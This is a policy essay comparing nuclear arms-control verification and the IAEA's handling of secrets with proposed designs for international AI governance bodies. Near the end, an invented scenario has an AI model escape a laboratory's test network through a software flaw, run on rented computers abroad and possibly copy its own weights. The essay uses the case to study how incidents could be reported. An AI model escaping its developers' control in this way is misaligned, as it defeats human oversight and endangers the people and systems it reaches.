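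Under New START, the United States and Russia told each other when they moved or changed their weapons. Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuelled long-range missile left its factory at Votkinsk, so that American satellites could watch for it. The two countries exchanged more than 25,000 such notifications and carried out over 300 inspections, according to buzb.uz's *New START expires*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, says that New START was the first arms-control treaty to require countries to state how many warheads each deployed missile carried.

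Inspectors could check this number without seeing a warhead. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that they chose one missile at short notice and counted its re-entry vehicles, the cones that protect warheads as they fall back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the cones as long as the inspectors could still count them.

Each country could make up to ten inspections of this type a year. Suppose that Russia had secretly put an extra warhead on one missile in ten. If American inspectors had used all ten inspections to check randomly chosen missiles, they would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one violation in a year (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). They would probably have missed an extra warhead on a single missile, but that would hardly have changed the military balance.

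New START's inspectors could count the warheads on a missile directly, which also let the two countries disclose less about their missile tests. The START I treaty, signed in 1991, had assumed that every missile of a given type carried as many warheads as that type had carried in tests. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*, checking this required extensive flight-test data, which also shows how a missile performs.

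The treaty's biggest gap was the weapons it left out. It did not track warheads after they were removed from deployed missiles, and it counted each bomber as one warhead even though some could carry 16 or more. It also ignored short-range nuclear weapons, of which the American government thinks Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000. Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, blames this gap partly on the difficulty of checking individual warheads without exposing secrets. Perry proposes keeping an encrypted record of each warhead's movements, which would let a country prove it was following the rules without revealing where the warhead was. The State Department saw a prototype in 2023, but no treaty uses such a system.

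### What ended in February 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, but the United States and Russia had stopped sharing most of the information three years earlier. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing American support for Ukraine among other reasons. Russia then stopped sending data, notifications and flight-test recordings, and the United States did the same in response, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

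The expiry of New START ended the legal limits on weapons, the ban on interfering with the satellites each side used to monitor the other, and the obligation to exchange data. The data exchanges might otherwise have resumed if relations had improved. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the limits for another year, without verification. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States never formally replied. A few days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that his country would respect the limits as long as the United States did.

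American intelligence could still estimate Russia's forces without inspectors, though less precisely. The State Department concluded that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have gone slightly over it at times. Inspections could have helped establish whether it did. The Federation of American Scientists expects both countries to rely more on worst-case assumptions when they plan their forces. It estimates that both deployed arsenals could nearly double if each country loaded as many warheads as it could.

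In November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks at their summit in Shenzhen. They set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

New START's data exchange survived Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 but not the full-scale war in Ukraine. An AI agreement that relied on regular reports between rivals would probably also be most vulnerable during a crisis, when the reports would be most useful. Governments would need to keep their own means of monitoring each other even while they were receiving reports.

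### How the IAEA handles secrets

The two members of New START sent their data directly to each other, whereas members of the IAEA give information to an organisation that must withhold some of it from other members.

The agency's statute forbids its staff to disclose industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn at work. Under its standard inspection agreement, only officials who need a country's information to do their jobs may see it. A government can also ask inspectors to study its most sensitive plant designs on its own premises, so the drawings never go to the agency's headquarters in Vienna.

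A government may reject individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. This lets it keep out suspected spies, but it can also weaken the inspections. In September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors.

The rules seem to protect raw data better than they protect conclusions. The agency sends confidential reports to the 35 governments on its Board, and journalists often obtain them before their official release. AFP's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* quotes a confidential June 2026 report about the agency's lack of access to Iranian nuclear sites. Any government that received the report could have leaked it.

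Governments also give the agency intelligence about one another. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly checked what countries had declared. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme showed that inspectors also needed to know where to look for undeclared sites, and most of that information came from countries with spies and satellites.

An early test came in February 1993, when Hans Blix, the agency's director general, showed the Board American satellite photographs of two sites where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The Board demanded access. North Korea refused, and the following month it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended that decision in June. The intelligence had helped the agency find evidence of a violation, but the agency could not force North Korea to open the sites.

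The agency also has to check whether the intelligence is true. In early 2003 the United States gave it documents that seemed to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The agency's experts quickly found that the documents were forged, partly because they named officials who had already left their posts. The director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council less than two weeks before the invasion of Iraq.

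Keeping sources secret can be unfair to the accused country. A 2011 International Atomic Energy Agency report on Iran's past weapons work drew on information from more than ten member states. Iran called much of the material fake and complained that it had to answer documents it had not received. Some of the governments that supplied them would not let the agency hand over copies.

### Whether confidentiality leads states to share more

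A government that discovers a violation often has to choose between exposing it and protecting the spy or satellite that found it. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international organisation can solve this problem if it can receive, analyse and act on the intelligence without publishing it. The paper examines all known cases of countries seeking nuclear weapons, and new data on when governments disclosed intelligence. It finds that governments shared more intelligence after the IAEA became better at protecting it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell.

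*Secrets in Global Governance*, by Carnegie and Carson, extended the argument to other subjects, including war crimes and commercial information. It used interviews and data on how 106 international organisations handle sensitive information, according to a journal's *Spring 2021 (35.1) Review* (2021). Prosecutors of crimes in the former Yugoslavia, for example, often needed satellite photographs or intercepted messages to find mass graves or show who had given orders. Under the tribunal's rules, a government could give prosecutors information in confidence to help them find other evidence, and they could not disclose it without that government's consent.

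The IAEA's better handling of intelligence in the 1990s could plausibly have led governments to share more and made secret nuclear plants harder to hide, but the evidence doesn't separate its effect well from those of other changes at the time. The Cold War had just ended, and Iraq had shown how much inspectors could miss. The agency also began to test dust from nuclear sites for traces of undeclared work, and gained wider powers of access in countries that agreed to them. Any of these changes could have had either effect. The number of undeclared facilities is also uncertain, because researchers can count only those that somebody has found.

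Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that confidentiality also gives the governments supplying intelligence some quiet influence over the organisation. A country with many satellites can report its rivals' violations and stay silent about those of its friends. An AI body that accepted tips about hidden data centres would face the same problem, because the United States and China could collect far more of this intelligence than most other members.

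### Iran's accusations

Iran has long said that the International Atomic Energy Agency works for its enemies. Between 2010 and 2012 assassins killed several Iranian nuclear scientists, and Iranian officials claimed that the agency had exposed their names. In 2012 hackers stole data from one of the agency's old servers and published the email addresses of experts who had worked with it. That same year someone gave journalists a diagram that supposedly came from secret Iranian weapons research. The Carnegie Endowment (2012), an American think tank, cited a press report that officials from a country critical of Iran had leaked the diagram to strengthen their case. It urged the agency to handle information from outside sources carefully.

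The accusations became more serious after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again in 2026. In November 2026 the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, Mohammad Eslami, accused the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026). Later that month Iran's foreign ministry complained that the agency's reports kept reaching Western media early under American and European pressure, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) by the Russian state news outlet Sputnik.

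The complaint about early leaks is partly right, since journalists do get the reports, but this does not show that the agency leaked them. Outsiders have no good way to check the claim about Grossi. The attackers did not need inspectors to locate the main enrichment plants, because Iran had declared the one at Natanz years earlier and Western leaders had announced the existence of the one at Fordow in 2009. Secret information about a plant's layout would be more useful to an attacker, and the public can't know who had it. The best-documented case of spying through inspections still involves the UN's commission in Iraq, not the IAEA.

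The accusation also gives Iran a convenient reason to keep inspectors out. But a government that has just been bombed would have good reason to fear disclosure even if the agency had kept every secret. Iran told the agency in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed while it is* (2026). Better confidentiality rules would not remove that fear, because they limit what an organisation discloses but can't prevent its most powerful members from attacking.

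### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Governments made the first nuclear weapons, whereas companies build most AI. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, warn that companies competing for an advantage may give too little weight to national interests. The United States could give Russia a list of its missiles because it owned them, but it would have to get a list of large AI training runs from companies before it could share one.

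The IAEA is a better model for an AI agreement than New START because many of the nuclear plants it inspects belong to companies. Countries under full inspection must keep national records of nuclear material, including material in private hands, and inspectors compare those records with what they find. An AI agreement could work the same way, building on the national reporting duties that Belfield proposes. Ding's lesson about engineers would still apply, but the people who need to trust each other would often work for competing firms, and they would need their governments' permission to talk.

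Another difference is that AI models cost almost nothing to copy. New START could give every missile a serial number because nobody can duplicate a missile quickly. Numbering the copies of a model would be pointless, since anyone with the weights could make another. Inspectors could still number AI chips, which are physical and can be made by few factories. But chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because they give off no radiation, according to a study in Hatz's review, and limits on chips become much less effective once a developer publishes a dangerous model that needs only a few chips to run.

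The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, draws on the history of the first atomic bombs to argue that AI laboratories shouldn't put off safety research until they are close to building very powerful systems. Soviet spies learned the main ideas behind the bombs despite the secrecy at Los Alamos, where scientists designed them. A leading AI laboratory with similar security would probably have rivals close behind it and little time left for safety work. The ease of copying AI models strengthens this argument, because a rival that stole a finished model would not have to rebuild it from drawings and could close the gap even faster.

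AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Inspectors at a data centre might see hospital records or a bank's trading software, which isn't a risk at a missile base. To reduce that risk, a government could keep sensitive documents on its own premises, as the IAEA allows in nuclear inspections, and inspectors could ask a narrow question, as they did when they counted covered warheads.

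But the narrow question has to have a measurable answer. Inspectors under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty could tell a banned Soviet missile from a similar-looking permitted one by measuring the neutrons from its warheads. Fujimoto and Benz observe that there is no comparable test for harmful behaviour in AI. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, but experts do not yet agree on what would prove that it is safe. Counting therefore works for chips and perhaps for computing power, but much less well for what a model can do.

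A permissive action link does not make a bomb more destructive, so the United States could help a rival control its weapons without making each one more powerful. Many AI safety methods also improve performance, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and this is the difference from the nuclear case that makes sharing them hardest.

Nuclear safety could also add to military strength, since a government that trusted the locks on its nuclear weapons could send them to more bases. Similarly, in one of the models in Hatz's review, spending on safety can increase the overall danger of a technology race by encouraging developers to use immature systems sooner. A government should therefore also ask whether a rival would respond to an AI safety method by taking more risks.

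The distinction between sharing an idea and sharing a device is still useful. Warning a rival's developers about a weak safeguard, without giving them the fix, would resemble McNaughton's speech. But unlike a warhead lock, even a complicated program can be sent as a file, and a rival might be able to use it without years of contact between engineers. Complexity therefore offers less protection against misuse than it did with nuclear devices.

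Some proposals would give AI its own permissive action links, so that a model could not run without authorisation. A software-only lock would do little against thieves who had the whole model, because they could try to remove the lock. Tying it to the chips could make it stronger, but rival countries developing such a lock together might have to show each other how their chips work. They would face the problem that the United States and China had with warheads in the 1990s, with commercial secrets at stake as well as military ones.

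## Designs that give a government a seat without showing it everything

Rival governments that refuse to show each other how their chips work could still belong to the same AI body if it did not share the same information with every member. Researchers and the British government have proposed several ways to do this.

| Proposal | Who is heard | Who votes | Who receives information | Who inspects |
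|---|---|---|---|---|
| US-China treaty | all members | the United States and China | those two get everything, others get summaries | a technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| International AI agency | all members | a board, if it copies the IAEA | the agency's staff | the agency |
| Allied partnership | the United States, its allies and companies | the partners | the partners | the partners |
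| Two-track summits | leading states and companies in one track, other invited states in the second | states in the leading track | whoever attends | nobody |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | G20 members, by consensus | governments and the public | independent experts, who check developers |

### A treaty run by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that campaigns against building superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model.

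An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would make important decisions by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, and either country could veto its decisions. Other members could suggest amendments and attend a review every three years, but would have no vote. Even medium-sized training runs, those above 10²² calculations, would normally need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site. A Chinese inspector could therefore stop a French university from training a model, and France would have no similar power over other countries.

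The technical body would pass everything it received or produced to Washington and Beijing. Other members might get a summary of its test results, and the council could show secrets to states it invited to a discussion. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that each will insist on judging the evidence for itself. A small council could also react faster when the technology changes.

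But a rule against withholding anything would discourage other countries from helping. If French intelligence told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data centre, the tip would go to Beijing, which could move the chips and look for the source. The draft also promises to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, which is hard to reconcile with giving both governments everything.

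A more serious weakness is that both council members must approve any surprise inspection, so each can block inspections of its own sites. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it within 12 hours. Inspectors would still be present in declared Chinese data centres, but if China refused an inspection of an undeclared one, the United States would have to rely on its spies.

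If it found one, the treaty would let it respond with sanctions, then sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, without first getting the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but since it works by consensus, an attacker with a seat could probably block any finding against itself. Peace between the two main members would therefore depend mostly on deterrence, as it does now, though they would have much better information.

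The draft deals with leaks mainly by trying to prevent them. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training site, and the site would log who looked at what. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. It is hard to imagine either superpower doing this. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let each country permanently shut off the other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

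Taiwan needs a special arrangement because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a member. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspection without having a seat, as it already does for nuclear material. It is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States.

### An agency for everyone and a laboratory for allies

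Belfield would separate checking AI from building it. An International AI Agency would set standards for national rules on frontier AI, monitor whether countries met them, and help members share research and benefits. It could grow out of the network of AI safety institutes and the AI summits, starting with joint tests of models and then trial inspections of data centres. China could belong to this agency. Alongside the agency, the United States and its allies would work with companies to train frontier models in a few heavily guarded facilities.

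Belfield argues that, as training gets more expensive, a joint allied project would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to big technology companies or a single government. This arrangement would let China help run the checks without learning how the allied models work.

China would probably object that it had to accept inspections while its rivals built the most powerful AI together, much as the Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan. The agency would also have to decide whether to inspect the allied facilities. Chinese members of its staff might expect to enter them if it did, but China would have little reason to open its own data centres if the allied ones were exempt.

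The main incentive Belfield proposes is access to chips. Under a separate agreement, only countries whose rules the agency had certified could import the most advanced ones. Offering this to China would require the United States to reverse its policy, since it tightened its export controls again in November 2026. The offer also becomes less valuable as Chinese companies learn to make better chips.

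A country that cheated or left would lose its chip imports, but this penalty would work slowly. If a country had 100,000 chips and normally replaced a fifth of them each year, then one year after the cut-off it would still have 80,000, enough for a large training run. Scher and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which a country joins to build up its chip industry and then withdraws.

Leaks would matter far more in the partnership than in the agency, because the partnership would hold the model weights, while the agency could work from anonymised reports of how much each data centre was used. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A shared facility could afford better guards, but it would also bring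 in staff from several countries, any of whom might be a spy.

### Summits with two tracks

A summit series demands much less of its members. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) proposed splitting the meetings that began at Bletchley Park into two tracks, one on the most advanced AI and one on using AI in the public interest. Its 30 authors, who did not all agree with every recommendation, include Belfield and researchers from Google DeepMind, Beijing and Shanghai.

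States would qualify for the first track on criteria such as their AI capabilities, authority over leading developers, experts and regulations. The group would review these criteria from time to time. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The second track would include a broader set of countries. Velasco and colleagues wanted to keep one forum for the most capable systems because no other existed. They feared that a long agenda would turn the summits into another general debate about technology.

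The leading states would have considerable power over the summit. They would set the first track's agenda, choose the host from among themselves and help decide whom to invite to the second track. Which states counted as leading would depend on the criteria. Ranking states by computing power would favour the United Arab Emirates, for example, while giving more weight to regulation would favour the EU.

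These drawbacks are tolerable because participants would hand over so little. There would be no inspections, and each government would decide what to disclose. A government that broke a promise would face awkward questions at the next meeting, but it could stop attending if it lost interest. If the United States or China stopped attending, however, the first track would lose its purpose. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a dialogue that July, describes a split that makes this a real possibility.

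### The Manchester Compact

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use an existing group whose members include both rivals. Britain will chair the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union, in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims for a "Manchester Compact":

- people can control AI and tell when it is going wrong;
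- developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham argues that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain's AI Security Institute told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also thinks governments should take the biggest decisions rather than technology companies, Koopman reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* (2026). He has presented Britain as an honest broker, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026).

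The United States may not want a broker. On 1 September a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026). The next day G20 ministers meeting in North Carolina agreed on a joint statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). The statement included principles that favour relying on existing rules for each industry and adding regulation only where a technology raises new issues, as IANS reported in *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

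American policy could still change, but time is short. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, describes an administration that wants other countries to follow its lead on AI while its officials disagree. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, mentions internal disagreements and the difficulty of satisfying both the United States and China.

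Burnham's announcement contains no voting rule, exit procedure or penalty. A state that broke the compact would probably suffer only embarrassment, and a later G20 chair could let the compact lapse. Incident reporting is the most sensitive part. Companies that expected their reports to reach every G20 government, including Russia's, would leave out anything an attacker could use.

Burnham also said that "elected governments" must shape AI's future, but the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia would have to agree to his compact. Britain could avoid some of these problems by acting alone. It has offered other countries the help of its AI Security Institute. It can do this without consensus and decide what to share with each country.

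### An escaped model

An invented case shows how a body with several tiers of access might work. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, an American laboratory discovers that an AI model has escaped from its test network. The model used a previously unknown flaw in common server software and is running programs on rented computers in Brazil and Japan. The laboratory can't yet tell whether the model copied its own weights.

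The United States belongs to an AI body with 50 members and a small technical staff, which follows this timetable:

| Deadline | Who learns | What they learn | What they do not learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 3 p.m. | the US government and the technical staff | activity logs, the software flaw, the model's results on tests of dangerous abilities | the weights |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | Brazil and Japan | which computers the model is using, what it is doing there and how to stop it | how the laboratory built it, its full test results |
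| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | all members and the public | that a model escaped, how serious this is and what precautions to take | the flaw, the laboratory's defences |
| Saturday, 9 a.m. | all members | answers to their questions, including whether the weights got out | the flaw, the laboratory's defences |
| After the software's maker has repaired the flaw | the public | how the model escaped | remaining security details, names of individuals |

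The Tuesday deadline is 36 hours after the discovery, and the Saturday deadline is five days after it. Scher and colleagues' treaty likewise gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge another government's concern and five days to explain itself.

Brazil and Japan hear about the accident early because they can shut down the computers. They need addresses and instructions to do this, but they don't need to know how the model performed on a biology test. The technical staff see the logs so that somebody outside the laboratory can check whether it is playing down the accident. The staff also tell the software's maker about the flaw.

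The public hears at the same time as the other members because a secret shared with 50 governments would probably leak. With the 2 per cent risk per government assumed earlier, the chance of a leak would be about 64 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if only Brazil and Japan knew. Publishing a short, accurate notice is better than letting a partial leak start a panic.

Under Scher and colleagues' treaty, the technical body would also have to give China the logs, including a description of an unrepaired flaw that Chinese state hackers could then exploit. The invented body avoids this, but only because China accepts the staff's word that the accident is under control.

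The problem gets much harder if one of the rented computers is in Shenzhen. China is then an affected state, and its officials need the computer's address. They may also find a copy of the weights on the machine, and no rule could reliably stop them from keeping it. The United States should probably tell them anyway if the model is still active, because the danger is immediate and the company that owns the computer may find the copy itself. The two governments could agree in advance to erase such copies in front of observers, though neither could be certain that the other hadn't already made another.

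The timetable would also fail if the model spread quickly. Once it had reached 20 countries, the staff would have to warn everyone at once, and the separate tiers would serve little purpose.

### Weak points of a tiered body

States dislike accepting a lower rank, which is partly why India rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China would also object to a lower tier in AI governance. Its vice-minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, called at the September G20 meeting for open, fair and non-discriminatory standards with the UN as the main channel, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

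The best answer is to make access depend more on the event than on the country. In the example, Brazil gets its early warning because the model is on a Brazilian computer, and Kenya would get the same warning in the same position. The body could also demand more from states in the top tier, such as more inspections, to offset their privileges. This would not satisfy everyone, because some permanent privileges would remain. If states could earn them by building frontier AI, the body would be rewarding the race it was meant to restrain.

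Limiting secrets to trusted governments does not prevent leaks either. The United States would be in the top tier of almost any AI body, yet in 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, a junior member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted hundreds of pages of secret American documents in an online chat group. The documents included intelligence about the war in Ukraine and about American allies.

The body can reduce the damage from leaks by collecting less and by letting people read the most sensitive records only at the laboratory. It can also give each member a slightly different text. Writing six sentences in two ways each produces 64 versions, enough to identify which of 50 members leaked a document. This works best against careless leakers, because a careful one could paraphrase the text, and two members could find the differences by comparing copies.

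The third problem is that members who see less cannot check those who see more. If the United States and China both wanted to hide an embarrassing accident, the other 48 members might never learn of it. Scher and colleagues would let the council invite other states to see secrets, but a council with something to hide would invite nobody, or only friendly states. It would be better to choose two or three ordinary members by lot each year and let their experts read the full reports. This would slightly increase the risk of leaks.

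The body could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each full report when it writes the summary and release the report itself some years later. Members could then confirm that nobody had altered the report in the meantime, but not that it was complete to begin with.

Another design avoids tiers by collecting only information that every member may see. The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let its members fly over one another's territory and take photographs, and any member could buy copies. The cameras could show objects about 30 centimetres across, which was enough to tell a tank from a lorry but not to make out many finer details. Small countries without satellites could therefore see the same pictures as the United States. Equal access did not prevent political disputes, and the United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021. An AI body could similarly share counts of chips or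 data centres with all its members, but not an investigation into how a model escaped.

### One body or several

Governments could also avoid tiers by keeping separate bodies, each sharing only what its members have agreed to share. This is roughly what exists now. The UN circulates general findings, the United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, the network of institutes compares testing methods, and some Pax Silica members have signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology.

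The legal scholar Matthijs Maas sees advantages in such a patchwork. According to Chesterman's review of his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), overlapping organisations can experiment and learn from one another. Separate bodies also limit the damage from a leak, and a dispute in one need not stop work in the others. No government has to formally accept a lower rank, although they all know which groups get the best information.

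One disadvantage is that some countries would be harder to warn about the escaped model. Japan belongs to the network of institutes and would probably hear from it quickly. Brazil is not among the network's founders, so the United States would have to find the right official in Brasília and explain the problem from the beginning. Poorer countries would also struggle to send experts to every body. And a country that belongs to two rival groups, as Kazakhstan does, could pass information between them, even by accident.

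Separate bodies may also miss cheating that one body would notice. Suppose a group of chip suppliers knows that a company bought 20,000 chips, while a separate inspectorate has counted 12,000 in the company's data centres. Neither would know that 8,000 were missing unless they compared records. The two bodies could agree to exchange totals without revealing designs or customers' names, but somebody would have to foresee the need and negotiate the agreement.

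A single body is most useful when every capable state must obey the same rule and inspectors must combine evidence from many sources, as under a ban on superintelligence. Its members must also be willing to accept its inspectors and punish violations. Several bodies suit times when trust is low and governments want help with particular dangers but disagree about membership and rules. They work best for tasks that one body can do without the others' information, such as running an emergency line.

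Chesterman objects that discussions of institutional design often ignore who has the power to create institutions, and observes that major international organisations have usually been created after a crisis. A serious accident might make governments accept a single inspectorate that they would reject today, though it would probably still not do everything. Scher and colleagues put all their rules into one text but expect governments to divide them among several agreements, as governments did with the rules on nuclear weapons.
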